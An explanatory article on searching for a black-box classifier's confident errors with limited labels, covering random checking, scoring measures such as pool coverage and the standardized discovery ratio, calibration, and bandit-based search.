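# Finding a classifier's failures by querying it: black-box search, coverage-based search and crowdsourcing

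## What it means to look for a classifier's failures by querying it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs, web pages into hateful and harmless, or scans into diseased and healthy. Developers train a classifier by adjusting a statistical model until its answers fit a large set of examples already labeled with the right category. The classifier then returns a label for every input. Most classifiers also return a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the label is right. If the confidences are accurate, about 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If fewer are correct, the classifier is overconfident, and its overconfidence is the difference between the confidence and the fraction of labels that are correct.

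People who rely on a classifier often did not train it, and they may not be able to see its training data or inner workings. They can still query it by sending it inputs and checking the labels it returns against the truth. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) gives the example of a physician who would be prudent to evaluate a closed diagnostic tool before using it in practice. Such a physician may have plenty of scans but has little time.

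A search for failures needs both predictions and true labels, and the labels usually take much longer to get. A model query is one request to the classifier for a prediction. It is usually quick, and a script can send thousands. Checking whether a prediction is right requires an oracle, the literature's name for whoever or whatever supplies the true label of an input. The oracle is usually a person, who works slowly, may want payment and sometimes gets the label wrong. The labelling budget is the number of true labels that a search may ask for, and it nearly always limits the search more than the number of model queries does. A common way to begin is therefore to run the classifier on a whole pool, a collection of unlabelled inputs typical of the intended use, and then choose a few of its predictions for the oracle to check.

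In some applications, people learn of a classifier's errors without searching for them. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, give the example of credit-card fraud, where the customer eventually tells the bank about a charge that the fraud detector missed. They were concerned instead with a filter that kept advertisements off hateful web pages. If that filter labels a hateful page harmless, its owner will usually never hear of it, so the owner has to search for such errors.

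### Confident errors and doubtful ones

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a classifier for cats and dogs. The dogs in its training photographs are all black, and the cats are all white or brown. Nose shape and whiskers would help to tell the animals apart, but colour separates them perfectly in these photographs, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour alone. If it does, it labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence, and nothing in the output distinguishes this error from a correct answer about a white cat.

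The white dog is a high-confidence error, a wrong prediction made with confidence above a chosen threshold. A low-confidence error is a wrong prediction that the classifier marked as uncertain, such as "cat" with confidence 0.55 when 0.5 is chance. Much of the literature calls these "unknown unknowns" and "known unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, but the use of these names has since changed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses "unknown unknowns" for any kind of failure that has not yet surfaced in testing, whatever the system's confidence. The terms "high-confidence error" and "low-confidence error" avoid this ambiguity.

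Owners of classifiers often have a safeguard against doubtful predictions. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes one in which a person checks a photograph only when the model is uncertain whether it shows a cat. This safeguard can catch low-confidence errors but misses high-confidence ones. Hardly anyone will have prepared for these confident errors, which is why Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, consider them the more harmful kind.

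The difference also makes the most natural search strategy, checking the least certain predictions first, a poor way to find confident errors. Active learning, a family of methods for picking the training examples most worth labelling, relies heavily on this rule. It turns up plenty of errors, but nearly all of them are low-confidence, so it would seldom lead to the white dogs. Attenberg and colleagues remark that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look" when the aim is to find confident errors. The rule serves other purposes well. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses it to label a whole data set with at most a chosen fraction of mistakes, a task for which it makes sense to have experts label the inputs on which the model is most uncertain.

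Some errors also do more harm than others, and a search can concentrate on the more harmful kind. The critical class is the predicted class whose false positives are harmful. Lakkaraju and colleagues choose "cat" in their example, so their search covers only the inputs that the classifier confidently labelled as cats. For the advertisers' filter, the critical class would be "harmless", because the damage comes when the filter gives a hateful page that label.

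### Working without the training data

Buyers of a classifier often don't get its training data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, for example, may get only the program. Other classifiers run on the seller's computers, and customers query them over the web. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, gave services from Microsoft, Amazon and IBM as examples. Customers apply such a service to their own data, which probably differ from the provider's, so the accuracy they get may differ from what they expected.

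Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a case from the courts. COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his scores, and he argued that this use of the tool denied him due process. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) wrote for the state's supreme court that Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. An expert witness had testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The supreme court allowed the use of the scores, subject to limits and written cautions. One caution was that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample and that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

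Loomis could check the answers that went into his report and dispute the scores that came out, but he couldn't search for the tool's failures with only one report. Others examined the tool from outside, using many defendants' scores and records of what those defendants went on to do. Bradley cites a New York study that judged the accuracy of the recidivism scale satisfactory. She also cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as higher risks far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the Florida analysis, but both findings can be true, because a tool can have satisfactory accuracy on average while its errors fall mostly on one group.

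A searcher without the training data cannot, for example, measure how far each new picture lies from the photographs of black dogs and pale cats, a check that might well make a white dog stand out. The loss may be smaller than it sounds. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave two of their comparison methods access to the training set and had them pick the pool images furthest from it. On the cat and dog photographs, both did worse than the guided search, which had no such access. This shows that distance from the training set is a poor stand-in for error, since an unusual picture can still get the right label. Training data could still be useful in other ways, because the comparison methods were simple ones that the researchers devised themselves.

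The search also does not involve retraining. In active learning, the oracle labels some inputs, the developer retrains the model, and the retrained model determines which inputs to label next. Someone who can only query a classifier cannot change it, so each label instead adds to a description of its failures. The user can then stop relying on the classifier for the kinds of inputs it gets wrong, and the owner, if willing, can later retrain it on the errors found.

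What remains available varies from case to case:

- The predicted label alone. This is enough for methods that alter an image in small steps and watch for the label to change.
- The label with a confidence. The searcher can then separate confident predictions from doubtful ones, and can compare the number of errors found with the number that the confidences would lead one to expect.
- A pool, with some description of the inputs in it. The description need not match the one the classifier uses. Maurer and Bennette computed theirs from the pool itself.
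- A means of generating inputs, by altering existing ones or making new ones. The results are useful only if they are valid inputs, meaning that they could occur in use and have a clear true label.

A search can also use the answers it collects to build a surrogate model, a second model that imitates the classifier or predicts its errors. Maurer and Bennette predict errors with logistic regression, which they refit as the oracle's verdicts come in.

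### Why random checking finds so little

The obvious alternative to all this is to check a random sample. Attenberg and colleagues explain with a short calculation why that can fail. Suppose that 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and that a classifier errs on 5% of the hateful pages and on 5% of the harmless ones. (Their text gives the classifier a "95% error rate", which must mean 95% accuracy, since only a 5% error rate yields their figures.) A random sample of 20,000 pages then divides, on average, as follows:

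| | Classifier's label: hateful | Classifier's label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages (20) | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless pages (19,980) | 999 | 18,981 |

To find one hateful page that the classifier labeled "harmless", people have to inspect about 20,000 pages. They also see about 1,000 false alarms, so almost every error they find is of the less serious kind. Checking only the pages labeled "harmless" removes the false alarms but barely shortens the work, because 18,982 pages remain. The figure of 20,000 is an average, and a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabeled hateful page requires a sample of about 60,000. Attenberg and colleagues add that a reliable verdict on a page often takes more than one person's label.

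Even such a rare error matters, because at these rates a filter that processes a billion pages lets through 50,000 hateful ones. The calculation also leaves out how confident the classifier was. If only confident misses count, the search takes even longer. Attenberg and colleagues reckon that, for a capable classifier in regular use, finding a single error might take millions of samples from its confident positive predictions.

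One advantage of random sampling over guided search is that it gives a fair estimate of the classifier's overall accuracy. A guided search selects inputs the classifier seems likely to get wrong, so the error rate among them is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

### What a guided search has to assume

A guided search uses the errors already found to decide where to look next. Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions it depends on: that errors fall mostly in certain parts of the input space instead of at random, and that the features available to the searcher can distinguish those parts from the rest. A part that meets both conditions, such as white dogs, is a failure region. One can describe it, and the classifier errs there much more often than elsewhere.

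When errors share features, a search can find many more of them than random checking does. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 confident predictions, 50 of them wrong, and we can check 100. Random checking finds five errors on average. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 errors are among 80 pictures that share white fur and a long snout. A search that uses 20 checks to locate this group and the other 80 within it finds about 40 errors.

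Without the features that mark the group out, the gain disappears, even though there are as many errors as before. As far as the searcher can tell, every unchecked prediction is equally likely to be wrong, and finding one error gives no hint about where to find the next. Whatever the order of checking, 100 checks yield five errors on average. Lakkaraju and colleagues appeal here to the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), by which no search method outperforms another across all possible problems. However, a searcher with useless features could still use the classifier's confidence. Favouring predictions just above the threshold would probably work somewhat better than chance, but the extra errors found would be the least confident ones.

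In practice, features are usually only partly informative. If the searcher's description of each picture recorded only the animal's colour, the search could learn that the classifier is often wrong when it labels a white animal "cat". But it could not tell the white dogs from the white cats, so it would have to sample among them at random. Adding the shape of the nose to the description would let the search distinguish them.

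The evidence that errors cluster is encouraging, but some of it comes from clusters that the experimenters created. Attenberg and colleagues report that the errors people found in their classifiers looked like coherent areas that the model had missed rather than isolated oddities. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their search on four data sets. In three, they created the failure regions by withholding particular groups of examples from training. In the fourth, they trained classifiers on reviews of electronics and tested them on reviews of books, which is a more natural mismatch but still a systematic one. Errors that arise from blurred photographs or ambiguous sentences may well be scattered, and a guided search is little help in finding scattered errors.

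A searcher with a pool can use each verdict from the oracle to choose the next input. Lakkaraju and colleagues do this with a bandit algorithm, which divides its tries between groups that have already yielded errors and groups it has hardly sampled. If the pool is too small or lacks the rare cases, a program can generate new inputs and keep those that the classifier gets wrong. People can also supply failures from their own knowledge of the world. Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find web pages that their classifiers would get wrong. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines people with algorithms. An algorithm first learns readable rules that approximate how the classifier reaches its confident predictions, and workers then try to think of examples that fit a rule but get the wrong label.

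## Deciding which errors count and how to score a search

Two searches can use the same number of labels on the same classifier and find different errors. Which search did better depends on what the user wants the errors for. Bansal and Weld list several uses, including attacking a classifier, defending it against attack, and understanding its limits. They add that someone who only wants a more accurate classifier is probably better off with active learning. Before labelling anything, the user has to decide which predictions to search among and what would make one set of errors better than another.

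### The critical class and the threshold

Lakkaraju and colleagues searched only the confident predictions of the critical class, which excludes the rest of the pool before any labelling. For a diagnostic tool, the critical class would probably be "healthy", since a missed disease usually does more harm than a needless second scan. A search limited to "healthy" predictions cannot find false alarms, however many the tool raises. A hospital concerned about both kinds of error has to run two searches and divide its budget between them.

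The choice of class also affects how bad a classifier looks, and papers that use the same data set may search different classes. On the cat and dog photographs, Lakkaraju and colleagues searched among confident "cat" predictions, while Bansal and Weld, who had withheld black cats from training, searched among confident "dog" predictions. On a set of sentences about films, to be classified as objective or subjective, both teams searched the "objective" predictions. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, searched the "subjective" predictions for the same sentences and found hardly any overconfidence. They attributed the differences in overconfidence between their data sets partly to the class they had selected.

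The early work set the confidence threshold at 0.65. This is not very confident when there are two classes, because the predicted class always has a confidence of at least 0.5. Maurer and Bennette call the figure arbitrary and raise a more basic objection. A confidence of 0.65 means that about 35% of such predictions should be wrong. If someone checks 100 predictions at 0.66 and finds 34 errors, all 34 count as "high-confidence errors", but they show only that the confidences were accurate.

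A higher threshold reduces this problem but leaves fewer inputs to search, and 5% of predictions at 0.95 should still be wrong. The objection also applies only if somebody uses the confidences. If a hospital acts on every prediction alike, an error at 0.66 harms a patient as much as an error at 0.99. Even then, accurate confidences would let the hospital estimate the number of errors without buying any labels, by adding up 1 − c over the pool, where c is the confidence of each prediction. Labels would still show which patients the errors affected.

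A reasonable threshold is the confidence above which nobody would check the prediction. An owner who already has a person review every prediction with confidence below 0.9 has little reason to search for errors between 0.65 and 0.9.

### One point per error, minus the cost of labels

A pool of ten inputs is enough to compare the scores that researchers have proposed. The classifier assigns all ten to the critical class with confidence 0.9. Six lie in region A and four in region B. Inputs in the same region look identical to the searcher (similarity 1, distance 0), and inputs in different regions look entirely different (similarity 0, distance 1). The search labels five inputs and finds two errors, either both in A or one in each region.

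Lakkaraju and colleagues score each labelled input as

score = (1 if the prediction was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost

and add up the scores. The cost of a label lies between 0 and 1, and γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how heavily costs weigh against errors. They used γ = 0.2. The search earns 2 points for its errors and pays 5 × 0.2 = 1 for its labels, so its total is 1 wherever the errors lie.

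For images they set every cost to 1. The total is then negative when fewer than one check in five finds an error, which would often happen if a decent classifier were checked at random. But two searches that each request 50 labels both lose 10 points, so the cost doesn't affect which one scores higher. The cost matters more for text, where it rose with length, from 0 for the shortest text to 1 for the longest. An error in the longest review therefore earned 0.8 points, and an error in the shortest earned a full point.

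Bansal and Weld object to giving every error the same value. Under that rule, the sixth near-copy of a known error counts as much as the first error in a region that nobody suspected. Five errors bunched together count as much as five spread across a failure region, though the second set shows how far the region extends. An unusual error that will rarely recur counts as much as one in a crowded part of the pool, where many future inputs will fall. In their trial with the photographs, a search guided by this count returned mostly tabby cats near a cage. Lakkaraju and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and suggested that further errors of a known kind could lose value, for instance once the engineers have heard about it.

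### Rewarding errors that lie apart

Bansal and Weld's alternative is pool coverage. They assume that an error tells the user something about the inputs around it, and they measure how much of the pool lies close to an error already found:

pool coverage = sum over all pool inputs x of c(x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error found)

Here c(x) is the confidence of the prediction on x. If the search has found no errors, coverage is 0. In the example, two errors in A cover the six inputs there, which gives 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. One error in each region covers all ten and gives 9.0.

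The difference comes from how much each error adds to the score. The first error in A adds 5.4, a second error in A adds nothing, and an error in B adds 3.6. Bansal and Weld prove that diminishing returns hold in general: an error never adds more to a set of labelled inputs than it would add to any subset of that set.

Real inputs are rarely identical or entirely different, so coverage needs a rule that turns distance into similarity. They used e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how far an error's coverage extends. The score depends heavily on σ. If σ is tiny, each error covers only itself, and coverage is little more than a count of errors weighted by their confidences. If σ is huge, the first error covers the whole pool and later ones add almost nothing. The user has to choose a value in between that suits the size of the failure regions, but that size is usually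 unknown before the search.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the inputs near an error are misclassified too. One wrong prediction among 99 similar, correct ones covers all 100 inputs. Correct predictions add nothing to the score, although Bansal and Weld concede that they could help mark the edge of a failure region.

Maurer and Bennette found that an error can score highly even when the classifier's confidence in it is low, because the formula adds up the confidences of the pool inputs near the error. In a region of ten similar inputs, one with confidence 0.66 and nine with 0.95, an error at either confidence adds 0.66 + 9 × 0.95 = 9.21 to the score. A search can therefore score well by collecting low-confidence errors, which are easier to find, as long as they have high-confidence neighbours. In Maurer and Bennette's trials, checking the least certain predictions above the threshold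 achieved more coverage than the search designed to maximise it, though Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite.

Maurer and Bennette's own score separates the value of an error from its position. They borrowed it from the facility-location problem, in which a company chooses sites for, say, warehouses so that each site pays and no customer is too far from the nearest one. Errors take the place of warehouses and pool inputs the place of customers:

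facility-location score = sum over errors found of log(1/(1 − c)) − mean distance from the pool inputs to their nearest error

With natural logarithms, an error at confidence 0.9 adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score, so two add 4.6. If both are in A, each of the four inputs in B is at distance 1 from the nearest error. The mean distance over the pool is then 0.4, which lowers the score to 4.2. With one error in each region, the mean distance is 0 and the score stays at 4.6.

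If a prediction with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c, we expect to check 1/(1 − c) such predictions to find an error, which is about 3 at confidence 0.65, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Maurer and Bennette set the reward for an error to the natural logarithm of this number, so that a search with few labels does not concentrate on extremely rare errors. The rewards at those three confidences are 1.0, 2.3 and 4.6.

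This weakens the preference for doubtful predictions but doesn't remove it. If the confidences are accurate, the expected reward of one check is the chance of an error times its reward, (1 − c) × log(1/(1 − c)), which is 0.37 at confidence 0.65, 0.23 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.99. Ignoring distances, the best plan is still to check the predictions just above the threshold. With a plain count, the expected rewards would fall much more steeply, from 0.35 to 0.1 to 0.01. Only the reward without its logarithm, 1/(1 − c), would give every confidence the same expected reward, and Maurer and Bennette rejected it because it overvalues very rare errors.

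The two halves of the score are also on different scales. The rewards grow with every error, while the mean distance can only shrink. After 20 errors at 0.9, the rewards add up to 46, but the distance term in the example can never exceed 0.6, so position soon stops mattering. With raw pixel values as features, the distances could instead be large enough to outweigh the rewards. Maurer and Bennette note that a user can rescale either half to suit the application.

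Spread, a measure that Bennette and colleagues used in 2020, looks very similar to the distance term:

spread = mean distance from the pool inputs to their nearest labelled input

Bennette and colleagues introduce spread as a measure of how diverse the discovered errors are, but the formula includes every labelled input, whether or not the classifier got it wrong. A lower value means that the search ranged more widely. In the example, spread is 0.4 if the search used all five labels in A, and 0 if it used four in A and one in B, even if both errors were in A.

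Bennette, Dufek and colleagues doubt that rewarding diversity makes much practical difference, because rival searches had covered the pool about equally widely. That result describes the spread of all the inputs labeled, but Bansal and Weld worried about the spread of the errors found. Two searches can check equally varied inputs even if one finds all its errors in a single region.

### Rewarding errors that the confidences did not predict

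To compare searches that each pursue a different score, Maurer and Bennette needed a neutral measure, and they adapted one from biostatistics. A hospital that treats very sick patients will record many deaths even if its care is excellent. Statisticians therefore divide the number of deaths by the number to expect from the patients' initial risks, which gives the standardized mortality ratio. The standardized discovery ratio (SDR) treats errors in the same way:

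SDR = errors found ÷ sum over all labelled inputs of (1 − c)

The denominator is the number of errors that the confidences imply. An SDR of 1 means the search found exactly that many errors, and an SDR of 2 means it found twice as many. In the example, five labels at confidence 0.9 imply 0.5 expected errors, so finding two errors gives an SDR of 4, again regardless of where they lie.

The table compares the measures. The last column shows what happens if the search labels the whole pool and still finds only two errors.

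| Measure | Both errors in A, 5 labels | One error in each region, 5 labels | One error in each region, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors minus labelling cost (γ = 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pool coverage | 5.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Facility-location score | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| SDR | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Spread (lower is wider) | 0.4 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these measures depend on where the errors lie and others on how many labels it took to find them, but none depends on both. A user who cares about both has to report at least two numbers.

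A search that finds fewer errors can also have a higher SDR. Suppose one search spends 50 labels on predictions at confidence 0.7 and finds 15 errors, while another spends 50 at confidence 0.9 and finds 10. Going by the confidences, the first search should find 15 errors and the second should find 5, so their SDRs are 1 and 2. This ranking suits someone who wants to know where the confidences are wrong, since the first search found only as many errors as they implied. But the first search is better for someone who wants as many mistakes as possible to retrain on.

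A less obvious drawback is that SDR is a ratio, whereas overconfidence is a difference, so high SDRs are easier to reach among very confident predictions. If the first search had found 25 errors instead of 15, the classifier would have been right half the time at confidence 0.7, making its overconfidence on those inputs 0.2. That is twice its overconfidence on the second search's inputs, where it was right 80% of the time at confidence 0.9. But the first search's SDR would be only 25/15, or 1.7, compared with 2 for the second. The highest possible SDR, reached when every prediction is wrong, is 3.3 at confidence 0.7 and 100 at confidence 0.99.

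They are also easier to reach by luck. Five labels at 0.99 confidence have an expected 0.05 errors, so finding none gives an SDR of 0 and finding one gives 20. Similarly, *Regional variations in mortality and causes of death in Israel, 2009–2013* notes that mortality ratios tend towards extreme values where the expected number of deaths is small. For the same reason, the SDR of 4 in the worked example is weak evidence. If each of the five predictions independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, two or more would be wrong about 8% of the time.

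Medical statisticians deal with this by reporting a range. For models that predict a patient's risk, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends giving the ratio of observed to expected cases with a confidence interval, ideally for key subgroups too. *Prioritizing Emergency Medical Conditions for Health Policy Using a Stepwise Treatable-Death Framework*, a study of Korean death rates, calls a ratio significantly raised only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 1. It computes the interval from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. For the search with 10 errors against 5 expected, the same method gives an SDR between 0.96 and 3.7, so even with 50 labels the ratio is not quite significantly raised. A binomial interval, which accounts for the fact that 50 labels cannot yield more than 50 errors, starts almost exactly at 1. Both intervals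 assume that earlier answers did not affect the choice of inputs, but in a guided search they do.

A single error at confidence 1 makes the facility-location reward infinite, and SDR divides by zero if all the labelled inputs have confidence 1. Some classifiers report confidences rounded to 1.00, so a user may need to cap them slightly below 1.

### Calibration

SDR compares the errors with the confidences, so what it means depends on how accurate the confidences are. A classifier is calibrated if its confidences are accurate at every level p:

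P(correct, given confidence p) = p

To check this, one sorts labelled predictions into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the fraction that were correct. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

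Suppose a random sample contains 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at confidence 0.7, of which 70 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05. Because the formula uses absolute values, a classifier that was underconfident by the same amounts would get the same figure. SDR distinguishes the two cases. The expected number of errors in this sample is 10 + 30 = 40 and the actual number is 50, so the SDR is 1.25. An underconfident classifier would have an SDR below 1.

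When researchers began to measure searches this way, they had good reason to expect overconfidence. Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated and mostly too confident. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a simpler model, is also inherently overconfident, even with plenty of data and few parameters. Three of the four classifiers Maurer and Bennette tested their search on were logistic regressions, so some of the overconfidence they found may have come from the type of model rather than the gaps in its training data.

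Newer image classifiers are often underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this for three recent designs when it compared them with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in a thousand categories. One of the recent designs, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the images and had an expected calibration error of 0.094. If that whole gap is underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 77%, and a random sample would have an SDR of about 0.6. A search with an SDR of 1 would then be doing well, because it would be finding errors well above the usual rate. The fair comparison is therefore with the SDR of a random sample from the same pool.

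Some kinds of classifier do not show this underconfidence. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the models on skin images and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older studies. For vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that calibration is much less studied and cites several reports of overconfidence.

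An owner can often correct the confidences before the search starts. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them into confidences. The owner picks the constant that best fits a set of labelled examples. This method cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. Bennette and colleagues applied it to all their classifiers in the 2020 study so that the errors they found would reflect systematic weaknesses rather than generally inflated confidences.

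The correction holds only for inputs like the examples used to fit it. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling made one of the recent models, EVA, worse calibrated on heavily corrupted images. A buyer whose inputs differ from the seller's therefore cannot assume that the seller's correction still works.

### Why a high SDR does not prove overconfidence

Bennette and colleagues prove that a classifier with an expected SDR above 1 must be overconfident at some level of confidence, meaning that it is right less often than its confidence implies. The theorem assumes that the labelled inputs are a large random sample, each drawn independently from the pool.

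The proof is by contradiction. If the classifier were right at least as often as its confidence at every level, a prediction with confidence c would be wrong with probability at most 1 − c. The expected number of errors in the sample would then be at most the sum of 1 − c over its predictions. That sum is the denominator of SDR, so the expected SDR could not exceed 1.

The published proof treats the expected value of a ratio as the ratio of two expected values, which is only approximately true in general. The theorem still holds, because if we fix the confidences of the sampled inputs, the denominator is constant and the argument is exact for any sample size.

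A guided search breaks the theorem's main assumption because it does not sample at random. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "cat" with confidence 0.9, and 90 of them do show cats, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence. The other ten show dogs, and all ten are among the 20 photographs with snow in the background. If a search learns this and checks those 20, the expected number of errors at 0.9 confidence is two. The search finds ten, which gives an SDR of 5, although the classifier is not overconfident on the 100 photographs as a whole. It is overconfident on the 20 with snow, where it is right half the time, and underconfident on the other 80, where it is always right, and the two cancel out.

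*Beyond calibration* (2022) points out that a calibrated confidence is an average over all the inputs that share it and need not be the true probability for any one of them, though the two are commonly confused. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) makes the same point about language models, whose calibration error can be zero while some answers deserve more confidence and others less. Both papers use the term "grouping loss" for the harm done by giving one confidence to inputs with different chances of error. A guided search with good features exploits these differences in the chance of error.

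Bennette and colleagues therefore claim only that an SDR above 1 from such a search suggests overconfidence. It could also come from uneven confidences like those in the snow example, or from luck, especially if someone ran several searches and reported the best. For a user who wants to understand the classifier's limits, the snow photographs are a useful discovery whatever the overall calibration, as long as the pattern is real. The user could test that with a fresh random sample of snow photographs, leaving out the ones that first suggested the pattern. The theorem would then apply to that region by itself.

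## Choosing which inputs to label with bandit and greedy search

After choosing a critical class, a threshold and a score, a user still has to decide which input to label next. The simplest rule, least-confident-first, is to check the predictions above the threshold in order of increasing confidence. This rule doesn't use the labels already collected to choose the next input. Three searches from 2016 to 2018 were designed to improve on it by using every label to re-estimate where the remaining errors are. All three need a pool of inputs, some description of those inputs and the classifier's confidences, but not the training data.

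### Grouping the pool by description

Lakkaraju and colleagues first divide the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidences. They reason that a classifier probably treats such inputs alike, so if it is wrong about one, it may well be wrong about the others. Each group has a short, readable description made up of conditions such as "white fur and long snout". A standard program for finding frequent patterns generates a long list of candidate descriptions.

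Every candidate has a weight, and a low weight marks a good group:

weight = λ₁ × (distance of its inputs from the group's own centre) − λ₂ × (their distance from other groups' centres) + λ₃ × (distance of its confidences from their mean) − λ₄ × (their distance from other groups' means) + λ₅ × (number of conditions in the description)

The λs set how much each term matters. The aim is to choose descriptions that together cover every input at the lowest total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, and no known fast method always finds the best answer. So Lakkaraju and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the description covering the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight.

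Suppose the classifier labelled ten pictures "cat". Three show white animals with long snouts, three show white animals with short snouts, and four show brown animals. The description "white" covers six pictures but mixes two kinds of animal, so it gets a weight of 6. "Brown", "white with a long snout" and "white with a short snout" each get a weight of 1. The greedy method first picks "brown", which covers four pictures per unit of weight, and then the two narrower white groups, which cover three each. It never picks "white", which covers only one picture per unit of weight. In a real pool, several of the chosen descriptions may fit the same input, which then goes to the group with the nearest centre.

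The greedy method's total weight is guaranteed to be at most about ln N times the lowest possible, where N is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, that is a factor of about 7. The standard proof assumes positive weights, but the two subtracted terms could make some weights negative. Even if the guarantee holds, it covers only how tidy the groups are, not whether the errors concentrate in a few of them.

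Lakkaraju and colleagues tested that separately by measuring entropy:

entropy = − sum over groups of (group's share of all errors) × log₂(group's share of all errors)

Entropy is 0 if one group contains all the errors, and it rises as the errors spread across more groups. Eight groups with equal shares of the errors give an entropy of 3 bits. On the four data sets, the entropy was 32–37% lower than when the researchers shuffled the inputs at random among groups of the same sizes. Such a drop from 3 bits would leave about 2 bits, the entropy of four groups with equal shares. The entropy was also lower than with k-means, a common clustering method. That comparison is harder to interpret, because entropy depends on the number and sizes of the groups, and only the shuffled groups are certain to match on both.

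### Treating each group as a slot machine

Once the groups exist, the search has to divide its labels among them. A gambler has the same problem with a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Trying an unfamiliar machine uses up a coin that could have gone into the machine that has paid best so far. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slang "one-armed bandit" for a slot machine, and call each machine an arm. For Lakkaraju and colleagues, each group is an arm, each label is a coin and each error is a payout.

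The search first labels one random input from every group. From then on, it computes an index for each group and draws the next input at random from the group with the highest:

index = average score of the group's labelled inputs + √(2 × ln(labels in all groups) ÷ labels in this group)

The second term is a bonus for groups the search has rarely sampled. Bandit researchers call this an upper-confidence rule because the index is an optimistic estimate of what each group might yield.

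Suppose the search has found four errors among eight labelled inputs in group A and none among two in group B. If we ignore labelling costs, A's index is 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and B's is 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the search picks its next input from B. If the classifier is also correct on that input, B's index falls to 1.26 while A's rises to 1.27, and the search returns to A.

The bonus is large compared with scores that can't exceed 1, so a search with few labels uses many of them to explore. With 40 groups and a budget of 50 labels, the opening round alone uses 40.

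A slot machine's payout rate stays the same however often people play it. A group shrinks as the search labels its inputs, and the proportion of errors among those that remain can change. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older results less weight:

weight now of an earlier result = inputs left in the group now ÷ inputs left in the group then

Take a group of 20 from which the search had drawn 5 inputs at the earlier time and has drawn 10 by now. The weight is (20 − 10)/(20 − 5) = 0.67. If the search had spent the intervening labels on other groups, the weight would still be 1. The discounted numbers replace the plain ones in both parts of the index. (The sentence that explains this ratio in the paper has it upside down, which would make old results count for more than new ones. The formula in the paper is the one given here.)

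The case for this discount is weaker than it looks, because the search draws at random within a group, so the order in which errors turned up doesn't help predict errors among the remaining inputs. Five errors followed by five correct predictions should give the same forecast as the reverse order, but the discount makes the forecast lower. The discount also shrinks the group's label count, which raises the bonus, and the larger bonus may explain some of the benefit in the experiments.

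Those experiments gave the search a budget of 20% of the confident predictions and averaged 100 runs. They measured regret, which is how far the search's total score falls below that of an ideal search that always draws from the group with the highest expected score. On three data sets, the shrinking-group rule had less regret than any other bandit rule that Lakkaraju and colleagues tried. On the Amazon reviews, a general-purpose discount did slightly better, but its performance depended on choosing the right discount factor. The full search, with the descriptive groups, also had less regret than random checking, least-confident-first and the two methods that picked inputs far from the training data.

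Among the photographs, one group contained white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs. The training set had included no white or brown dogs. The search chose chihuahuas for labeling until none were left, returned often to the brown dogs, and chose few white cats. Given such a finding, an owner could withhold the classifier's answer whenever a new picture fits the chihuahua description.

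### Searching for pool coverage

Bansal and Weld also use groups, but their search scores individual inputs. For each unlabelled input it computes

expected gain = estimated chance that the prediction is wrong × pool coverage that the error would add

and it labels the input with the highest expected gain. The estimated chance combines a starting value with the results from the input's group:

chance = (λ × starting chance + errors found in the group) ÷ (λ + labels spent in the group)

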